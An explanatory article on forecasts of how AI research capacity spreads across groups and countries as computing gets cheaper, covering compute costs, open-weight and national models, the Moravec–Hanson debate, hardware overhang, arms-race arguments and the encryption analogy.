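# Forecasts of how AI research capacity spreads across groups and countries as computing becomes cheap

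## What it means for AI research capacity to spread

AI research capacity is the ability to develop artificial intelligence systems, as distinct from using ones that others have built. Forecasts of its spread concern which groups and countries will have this ability as computing becomes cheap. In the 1990s, some forecasters reasoned that cheap, powerful computers would let many groups and countries pursue machine intelligence. Computing is now far cheaper, but according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems is in two countries, in practice the United States and China. Disagreement about what comes next is partly factual, but much of it arises because people use "capacity", "cheap" and "computing" to mean different things.

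Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In training, the developer feeds data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Running the model, called inference, means applying the finished parameters to new input. Both take computing power, or "compute", and developers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it performs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, with skilled people needed to combine them. They also point out that people can easily copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical goods from a very concentrated supply chain, and this difference matters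 for any forecast of spread.

### Five levels of capacity

The easiest way to use AI is to pay for it as a service. Customers of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, send text to the company's servers and get text back. Many of them pay by the token, a small unit of text, and nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year this way, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The customer never holds the model, so access can end suddenly. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

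Running an open-weight model removes that risk. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, and the developer cannot take them back after releasing them. AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, offers Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a language model for Southeast Asia, as a free download. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* describes compressed versions for local hardware that store each parameter in 4 or 8 bits. The model has about 32 billion parameters, so the 4-bit version needs roughly 16 gigabytes of memory for them, which one high-end graphics card can supply. Some free models are still expensive to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each.

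The Singaporean model was also made by adapting an existing model, which means training it further on new data. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had already trained the underlying model, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the adaptation added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, or about 0.3 per cent as many. Training compute for a model of a given size grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the adaptation probably took a few thousandths of the compute Alibaba had used. Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation, and Alibaba gave technical support.

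A team that trains a comparable model from scratch uses no one else's parameters, so it has to collect trillions of tokens, choose the network's design and pay for the entire training run. Switzerland's Apertus is a public model trained this way, comparable to models that already existed but not to the best of its day. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists both Apertus and SEA-LION as national models that governments chose to build, although SEA-LION's recent versions start from other developers' parameters. According to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, one of those versions starts from Apertus. Counts of national models therefore need to distinguish models trained from scratch from those built on existing parameters.

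The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, together with the developers who build them. Advancing it means building a model more capable than any that exists. Anthropic, one of those developers, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, both to train its models and to run them for customers. That is more than a hundred times the S$70 million that Singapore set aside for its whole national language-model programme.

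Singapore can therefore use, run and adapt advanced models even though it has not trained a model as good as Qwen, let alone Claude. Its government acknowledges this. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) said that SEA-LION is not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards. Many governments are in a similar position. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, tracks national model projects and finds that most of those that disclose their starting point are adapted from foreign open-weight models. Training from scratch is also spreading, though below the frontier. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 21 such projects as of June 2026.

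It is debatable how much independence a country gains by adapting a foreign model. Chatham House, the British policy institute, judges that relying on foreign open models is significantly better for middle powers than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but is still a form of dependence. These countries depend on foreign developers mostly for new versions. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, Singapore would keep every model it had downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for a better one. It has already changed suppliers once, when it moved this line of models from Meta's family to Alibaba's. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude that most states could control how they run and deploy models but could not train them at the leaders' pace.

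### Three costs

"Computing becomes cheap" can refer to the cost of a unit of computation, a fixed capability, or a frontier training run. These costs are related. If a training run needs F operations and a dollar buys p operations, the compute for the run costs F ÷ p dollars.

The price of a unit of computation depends only on p, which economists of computing call price-performance. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. This means the price of a given amount of computation has fallen by about a third each year. Epoch divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted money spent on them. Performance per dollar grew almost not at all until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year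 as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate uses the peak performance listed on specification sheets and prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what those firms pay their manufacturing partners, so an outside buyer probably gets less for a dollar than the average suggests.

The cost of a fixed capability is the price, at a given date, of training a model to a stated level of performance. Here F shrinks as well, because researchers find methods that need fewer operations for the same result, which is known as improving algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives the example of an image classifier that reaches 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about two hundredfold. Two trends in the paper nearly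 account for this fall, and better algorithms contributed far more than cheaper chips. Hardware price-performance doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period, while better algorithms halved the required compute every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together they give a factor of 160.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent figure, for running models rather than training them. It collects current and past prices for running benchmarks, the standard tests of model performance, and finds that the price of a given score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Smaller and better-trained models lower the cost of both running and training, but prices also include the seller's margin, so this rate does not apply directly to training.

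Developers choose F for a frontier training run, and they have kept raising it because larger runs have consistently produced better models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020 and the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year. The formula gives a similar figure for costs, since 5 divided by the 1.49 from cheaper chips is about 3.4. Other estimates also show costs rising, but more slowly. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to estimate a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year, to hundreds of millions of dollars a run.

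The cost of a frontier run can rise even as computation and a fixed capability get cheaper, as long as developers enlarge their runs faster than chip prices fall. Lower prices may even encourage them to do so. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this pattern a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Falling costs let more developers reach a given capability (the access effect) and let every developer, including the richest, get more from the same budget (the performance effect).

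Suppose that a frontier training run costs $300 million today, that the cost of matching it falls fourfold each year, about as fast as for the image classifier, and that the cost of a new frontier run rises 3.5 times a year. In two years, a group with $19 million could train a model equal to today's best, but the newest model would cost about $3.7 billion. Whether research seems to be opening to hundreds of organisations or closing would then depend on which of these two costs one looked at.

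### Training, experiments and running

The cost of a training run is also a poor guide to the cost of research. AI developers use compute to train the models they release, to experiment, and to run trained models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) tested the popular view that the training run dominates development. They studied OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. For the Chinese firms, they estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, converted it into chip-hours and then dollars, and compared the total with the disclosed spending.

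| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Without that model, the share drops to about 12 per cent.

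Most of the rest is spent finding out what to train. Researchers test an idea on a small model, repeat the test at several larger sizes to see whether the gain holds, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. A group with only enough compute for one large run can follow a published recipe but has little means of improving on it. On these figures, a government that has budgeted only for the final run would need between four and ten times as much. A follower, meaning a developer that reaches a capability after the frontier has, might need less because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Denain and Wu looked for that saving and found it at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

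Developers run models for research as well as for customers. They have to run a model to test it or to generate artificial data with it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, consists largely of running the model repeatedly. Revenue from customers then helps fund further development. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the half-year in which it spent $8.95 billion on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a developer short of compute can run fewer experiments, train only smaller models and serve fewer users. It estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

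### What forecasters count

Forecasts of spread draw on a fairly stable set of factors:

- Price-performance, the amount of computation that one dollar buys.
- Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance.
- Budgets, which can outrun both: Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* has Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.
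- Chip supply, since money cannot buy chips that no one has made; the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Skilled people, whose pay Cottier and colleagues found to be among the largest expenses, with chips, in developing GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.
- Openness of methods and models, which determines how much a newcomer has to rediscover or retrain.
- Government policy, from subsidies for national computing centres to export controls on chips and, since June 2026, on models.

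Few forecasts use all of them. To project how many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2030, Epoch AI uses investment in the largest training run, the number of models released each year and the number that come close to the largest.

Forecasts depend largely on which factor the forecaster puts first, and there are four views. The oldest is that cheap computers will put AI research within the reach of many groups and countries. The opposite view is that frontier research gets more expensive even as computation gets cheaper, so a few rich firms end up doing most of it. A third view, between these two, is that each capability does spread, but only after a delay, during which the leaders move on to the next one. The fourth is that computers were never the main constraint, because skilled people and the institutions that train and keep them are harder to get than machines.

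## The forecast that cheap computers would put AI research within many hands

The oldest of the four views comes from writers who were trying to predict when computers would match the human brain. Few of them asked directly who would build such machines, so the case for spread combines arguments that different people made for different purposes. It has four premises:

1. Hardware powerful enough for human-level AI becomes cheap.
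2. Cheap hardware lets many groups experiment.
3. Given enough attempts, somebody finds the software.
4. Competition keeps everyone from abstaining.

If all four hold, many groups and countries will have the means to develop human-level AI, and at least some of them will go ahead.

### When brain-sized computing would be cheap

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate how much computing power would match the human brain. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about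 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec extended past trends in computing and predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a large factor. In a comment published with the paper, Anders Sandberg counted the signals passing between groups of cortical cells and arrived at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting the switching events inside a computation is a poor way to measure it, because what matters is the useful result. But an error of this size hardly affects the forecast. Moravec believed the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year, and at that rate a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

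Moravec pushed his dates back over time. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers trailed nervous systems by a factor of a million and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. By 2009 he thought closing the remaining gap would take another 20 or 30 years, because hardware prices seemed to be falling more slowly. Grace (2015) checked the forecast for the research project AI Impacts. She knew of no evidence for this slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with his earlier estimates. The 1998 prediction has held up well since. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, has a listed peak of about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second. This is close to Moravec's 100 trillion instructions, though the two units are not strictly comparable.

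However, 100 million MIPS is an estimate of the computing power needed to run a human-level program, and Moravec expected training one to take much more. He imagined that big factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would work through large training sets and produce settings to copy into every robot sold. If computing power per dollar doubles yearly, it takes about ten years to grow a thousandfold. So even on Moravec's assumptions, many people would own a computer that could run a human-level program about a decade before they could afford one that could train it.

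### Thirty years at one MIPS

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) used the history of AI as evidence that hardware sets the field's pace. He wrote that AI researchers in the mid-1960s had access to $10 million supercomputers, thanks to generous American defence funding after the launch of Sputnik. They had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. By the 1990s, many used personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Throughout the three decades to 1990, an individual AI program ran on about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect.

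Over the same period the number of computers in AI research grew greatly. By the late 1980s, the $10 million that once bought a single machine would have bought a thousand workstations, each about as powerful as the original. Moravec called this dilution, meaning that the field spread its gains from cheaper computing over more machines, so no program got a more powerful one. AI research therefore got thirty years of the access effect of falling costs and almost none of the performance effect. Around 1990 the machines stopped getting cheaper and started getting faster. A personal computer offered 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. Moravec observed that in those years computers began to read text and recognise speech, and robots began to drive themselves across the country.

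This history is good evidence that cheap hardware lets more people experiment, but it is awkward for the rest of the forecast. By Moravec's account, AI stalled in the same years that AI computers multiplied. Progress picked up once each program had more computing power. Chess, his main exception, fits the same pattern, because a few well-equipped projects did better there than many poorly equipped ones did elsewhere. The game's prestige persuaded large computer companies to lend their most powerful machines and persuaded engineers to design special ones, and chess programs went from hopeless in 1956 to world-champion strength in 1997.

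It is also unclear how much of the stall came from dilution. Moravec also blames falling budgets, since defence funding shrank after the Vietnam War. If the cuts were the main cause, cheap computers mostly allowed a poorer field to carry on. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) gives a reason to think that cheap hardware helps research even when programs don't get bigger. Researchers can run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. But a group with a large budget can get the same benefit by buying faster machines.

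### Ten researchers or a thousand

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson noted a tension between spreading computers and speeding up progress. He asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any AI researcher can use. If it depends on the typical computer, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the most powerful one, Moravec would have to show that no AI researcher had used a big machine between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, a computer made of thousands of small processors.

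Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. This seems inconsistent with his $10 million machines of the 1960s, unless researchers were only borrowing time on them. He had found the Connection Machines disappointing. He spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation already gave him 20. He agreed that moving all the equipment to one per cent of AI sites would have given each of them a hundred times the computing, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress, but he thought the political fallout would have cost the field 90 per cent of its funding. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's reasoning the plan was still worthwhile, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would leave each of them ten times better off.

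Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, and he offered a simple model to explain his intuition. A researcher and a workstation with its support each cost $100,000 a year, so 1,000 researchers with workstations cost $200 million a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles each year. Closing this millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings, so the hardware is ready in year 20. With fewer researchers, each can have a larger computer, and a computer *k* times as powerful reaches the required speed log₂ *k* years sooner.

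Moravec spoke of firing people and spending the money on computers, but he redistributed only the existing computer budget and left out the fired researchers' salaries. If the total budget stays at $200 million and *N* researchers remain, each can have 2,000/*N* − 1 times as much computing as each had originally. The table compares his dates with the dates this formula gives.

| Researchers | Computing each (Moravec) | Hardware ready (Moravec) | Computing each, salaries reinvested | Hardware ready, salaries reinvested | Researcher-years by Moravec's date |
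|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | year 20 | 1× | year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | year 19 | 3× | about year 18 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | year 17 | 15× | about year 16 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | year 14 | 199× | about year 12 | 140 |

Reinvesting the salaries helps Hanson's side by only a year or two. The rate at which prices fall matters more, because a group gains more by outspending everyone else when prices fall slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 21 months for recent AI chips. At that pace, a hundredfold advantage in computing equals over eleven years of price declines instead of under seven.

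All these dates are for hardware, and Moravec doubted that ten people could have the software ready in time. He wrote that natural intelligence had come from a great deal of trial and error. Information technology was repeating the process about ten million times faster, in his view, only because hundreds of thousands of people were contributing, mostly in small ways and occasionally in large ones. Many of those contributions depended on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is the best argument in the exchange for wanting many people to have computers, because a thousand people who try different things are more likely to find the right idea than ten people with better machines.

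Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials that AI requires, the cost of each trial, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Ideally, it would include a production function, an equation that gives the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers and the power of their machines. One could then work out the best research plan. (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) later attempts such a function, with compute and labour as inputs.) Hanson added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

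The last column of the table shows how much depends on the number of researcher-years the discoveries require. Suppose that they take 5,000 and that people can make them on weak machines. A thousand researchers would finish in five years and then wait fifteen more for the hardware, while ten would take 500 years. On Moravec's hardware dates, the fastest plan would employ about 275 people, who would finish after some 18 years, at about the time their computers became powerful enough. If the discoveries took only 140 researcher-years, ten people would be enough. Neither Moravec nor anyone else had an estimate of that number, so the exchange could not settle how many researchers AI needs.

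Even if Moravec was right about the lottery tickets, one organisation can hold many of them. His model depends on the number of researchers, and a thousand researchers might work in a thousand garages or for one company. He leaned towards companies. In the same exchange he predicted that commercial research would become more important, leaving academic AI to train people and fill niches, and that Microsoft or some other firm might greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers. Competition would then lead firms to "the optimum trade-off between faster typewriters and more monkeys". That fairly describes the present industry, and such competition does not require many groups.

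### Whether more attempts would find the software

Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of steady progress (chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition) came from areas many AI researchers had long avoided because they needed so much computing. These researchers worked instead on problems where they thought programs were limited by how little knowledge they contained, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster computers to help there.

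In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already sufficient for human-level intelligence. McCarthy thought the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. On McCarthy's view, cheap computers would let many people do AI research without bringing most of them any closer to success.

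Moravec answered that McCarthy and his followers had tried to copy the conscious surface of thought, while most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help to acquire that knowledge. Moravec replied that evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including the failures. He argued that if small, individually useful steps had led to intelligence once, engineers could follow a similar path, with the advantage of being able to look at the biological solutions.

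Later developments support Moravec's view that computing matters, but give less support to the idea that a cheap computer is enough. Developers now give their systems knowledge mainly through training, so problems that looked limited by knowledge turned out to depend heavily on computing too. But training works best at a scale that costs more than a workstation and that few groups can pay for.

### How long AI researchers would wait for the best machines

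In 1998, the best experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS, which was within reach of Moravec's target. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI research, because physicists and weapons designers needed them and human minds were plentiful. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," he wrote. When a reader, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million to reproduce human intelligence, Moravec answered that the true cost would be at least hundreds of millions and that hardly anyone expected a comparable payoff. He preferred to wait, because computing power grows exponentially with time but only in proportion to the money spent.

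In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated when AI researchers would be able to use computers as powerful as the human brain. He took Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound for the brain and 10¹⁷, based on a count of its individual connections, as an upper bound. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputer would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years before people working on general AI could use such a machine, or less if funding agencies came to see the potential.

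A ten-year delay implies that an AI laboratory has between a hundredth and a thousandth of the money that pays for the largest supercomputer, because the computing power a dollar buys grows 100 to 1,000 times in ten years if it doubles every 12 to 18 months. For one of the machines Bostrom mentions, a $94 million computer for the American nuclear weapons programme, that share would be between $94,000 and $940,000. Many universities and companies could raise that much. If AI research budgets had stayed this small, the first group to build a human-level system would have been one of many that could afford the hardware.

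Bostrom changed the measure in a postscript of August 2000. He wrote that the relevant figure for the date of superintelligence is how much computing power one can buy for, say, $100 million. His reason was that designers were getting more speed by connecting many processors, so the speed of a single processor no longer tracked the computing power available for a given sum. The change also affects who the forecast is about, though he does not mention this. Few groups can spend $100 million on a computer, and those that can need not wait ten years for the price to fall.

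IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower estimate in 2005, within Bostrom's range, and he noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. He and Moravec both forecast hardware well but misjudged funding, because AI companies eventually found investors willing to pay for the world's largest computers. The price of brain-scale hardware fell much as Moravec expected, but by then the leading developers were spending more than that.

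### Why nobody would hold back

The last premise of the argument is that groups able to do AI research will have strong motives to do it. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030. He thought no one could prevent it. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, research would continue, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". Bostrom similarly argued that every step towards superintelligence brings rewards, that no step offers a natural place to stop, and that a collective decision to ban the research might be impossible to reach or enforce.

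Vinge's claim assumes that if one group stopped its research, another would continue. This is very plausible if hundreds of groups have suitable hardware, because a single defector would defeat any agreement to stop. But if two governments control nearly all of the hardware, they might agree to stop and monitor each other. His premise therefore depends on how widely the hardware has spread, so it isn't independent evidence that the hardware will spread. Competition between two rivals is also enough to keep research going, so Vinge's argument supports the conclusion that somebody will build advanced AI, but not that many groups will.

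Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an extended abstract on AI arms races, explain why even a few rivals might fail to agree. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every participating country. A state that cheated successfully might gain so much power that the others could not punish it. This description was reasonable in 2011, but a training run that fills a large data centre is harder to hide, so the argument now applies better to small projects than to frontier ones.

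### If software comes last

Vinge also expected the software for AI to take many false starts, in which case AI would appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined what would follow if software lagged behind hardware in this way. They credit Moravec, Vinge and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff with the argument that processing power beyond the brain's will become inexpensive within several decades, and that human-level software would then probably follow within two decades more. Together these premises put human-level AI before 2060.

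In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. He thought they had a point, because the link was weak in many areas, though real in others, such as chess and computer vision. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights that have to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. This directly challenges Moravec's lottery, in which tickets bought at the same time are worth as much as tickets bought in sequence.

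They then considered how much computing power would be available when the software first worked. If hardware had been the obstacle, the first human-level AI would run on about the largest computer its makers could afford. They could not run many copies, and further progress would have to wait for more hardware. If software had been the obstacle, computers would by then be far more powerful than a human-level program needs. The makers could immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions, and use them to improve AI. Forecasters call this surplus a hardware overhang. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive relatively gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late.

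Sandberg's summary of the effects of such a surplus deals with speed and surprise. Societies would be unprepared, the first mover would have a large advantage, and developers would be tempted to neglect safety. He does not conclude that there would also be many rival projects. He suggests preparing institutions that could constrain the spread of the technology and limit arms races, so he plainly thought spread was possible, but he doesn't estimate how many groups would take part. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term in a similar way: as soon as one powerful AI system exists, many probably do. These could all be copies belonging to one developer.

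Shulman and Armstrong do not derive the number of rivals from cheap hardware either. In their model of an arms race, the risk of an accident depends on the number of competitors, the randomness of development times and the extra speed a team gains by accepting more risk. Their discussion of power suggests that it would become concentrated. The first five nuclear states tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and they argue that if AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of even a few months could put a country several technological generations ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) also assume a number of teams, and find that adding more can increase the danger.

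*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that once it becomes economically feasible to build a superintelligent system, the number of laboratories that can afford one grows as hardware gets cheaper. With a large enough hardware overhang, even small or low-budget teams might be able to build one. The paper treats this as a danger because more teams make racing worse and coordination harder. It suggests that large, well-funded teams should spend enough to stay at the frontier of hardware, so that one of them is likely to build the first such system.

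This inference also assumes that small teams can obtain the software, which the first developer may keep secret, and that they have access to the surplus hardware. An overhang depends on how much computing exists, not on who owns it. In 2010 most of the world's computing power served purposes other than AI, so a team with a breakthrough could have found spare capacity almost anywhere. Now leading developers build very large clusters specifically for AI and use them continuously. A method that suddenly made human-level AI possible with little computing would still create an overhang, but the owners of those clusters would hold much of it. Smaller groups could use the method too if they learned of it, but the owners could run it on far more machines from the start.

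### The comparison with encryption

Recent versions of the many-hands forecast rely more on better algorithms and open models than on Moravec's price curve. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that existing AI policy rests on a "Big Compute" paradigm, the assumption that advanced capabilities need conspicuous infrastructure. He expects smaller, decentralised, open-source models that are easier to modify and to train without detection. Felix Choussat, in a 2025 essay, thinks AI resembles encryption more than it resembles nuclear weapons.

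Before the 1970s, codemaking and codebreaking required either special machines, such as the Bombes that the US Navy bought for $50,000 each in 1943, or mainframe computers costing millions of dollars. Few organisations could afford them, which helped the American and British governments keep a near-monopoly. In the late 1970s academic researchers, including a small group at MIT, rediscovered and published methods that government scientists had developed in secret a few years earlier. Officials tried for two decades to restrict the publication and export of encryption, but failed as personal computers grew fast enough to run the methods and the internet carried them past export controls. Choussat argues that AI has the same features. It is expensive to design but trivial to copy, falling costs keep widening access to it, and commercial demand and a committed open-source movement help it spread.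 Unless governments intervene, he expects powerful AI to spread in the same way.

The comparison fits the use of AI well. The MIT group's method, RSA, was public by the late 1970s, but ordinary personal computers could not run it until the early 1990s. Cheap hardware then let anyone use it, much as a better graphics card lets its owner run a larger open-weight model.

The comparison with encryption works less well for research. The inventors of public-key encryption needed mathematics and very little computing, so a handful of academics could compete with a government agency. AI developers need large amounts of computing to find out which ideas work. Their goal is also different. Users of encryption need a code that attackers cannot break, and if attackers get faster computers, users can switch to a longer key, which takes little extra computing. A developer at the frontier of AI has to do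 better than rivals who are using the same cheaper computing to build larger models. Choussat recognises this and expects the developers with the most computing to reach dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments limited time to act. He also notes that leading companies now publish far less about their methods.

Choussat's price forecast is also hard to reconcile with his other figures. He estimates that training an AI to match expert scientists might take 10³⁵ FLOP, about ten billion times as much as GPT-4. He expects the cost to fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of the 2030s, yet he limits the total gain to about 250-fold from hardware and 10,000-fold from algorithms, or 2.5 million-fold together. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, a figure he uses, a run ten billion times as large would cost $10¹⁸ at the same prices. A 2.5 million-fold gain would reduce that to $400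 billion, still about a hundred thousand times his forecast. Choussat calls 10³⁵ an upper bound and thinks much less compute would probably be enough. He may be right, but then the forecast depends on how much less, which can't be estimated from the history of encryption.

Copying is the closest parallel between the two technologies, and it depends little on the price of computers. Choussat points to Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta gave only to approved researchers in 2023 but which appeared on a public forum within a week. *Is the cat out of the bag?*, an essay on who could reproduce advanced AI, ranks the causes of its spread very roughly by importance. The first is the theft, leak or deliberate release of trained models and algorithms, the second is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the third is cheaper computing. The first two give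 the recipient something close to an existing model. The recipient still needs the computing to develop the next one, and the essay estimates that others can reproduce a frontier system roughly as soon as they can spend a comparable amount, or somewhat sooner.

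## The view that rising costs concentrate research in a few firms

The cost of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models, fell by more than 99 per cent between 2006 and 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Over those years, universities went from building most of the largest models to building very few of them, which suggests that cheap computing alone is not enough to spread research.

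Some researchers think cheaper computing has helped to concentrate research in a few firms. Larger training runs produce better models, so when computing gets cheaper, developers tend to enlarge their runs instead of saving money. Their rivals then have to do the same or fall behind. A university with a flat budget therefore falls further behind the leading developers each year, even though its budget buys more computing.

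### When efficiency raises spending

This argument got a public test early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

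Epoch AI agreed with Nadella that spending would rise but thought the paradox was a poor reason to expect it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use. Drivers of more efficient cars mostly just save money, but more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. Whether efficiency raises total use therefore depends on the market.

Epoch's own argument rests on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI when AI gets cheaper. In the textbook model with a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on everything else is proportional to p^(1−σ), where p is the price of AI relative to other goods. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third each year. If p falls to a third as well, the ratio triples when σ is 2, stays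 the same when σ is 1, and falls by about 42 per cent when σ is 0.5.

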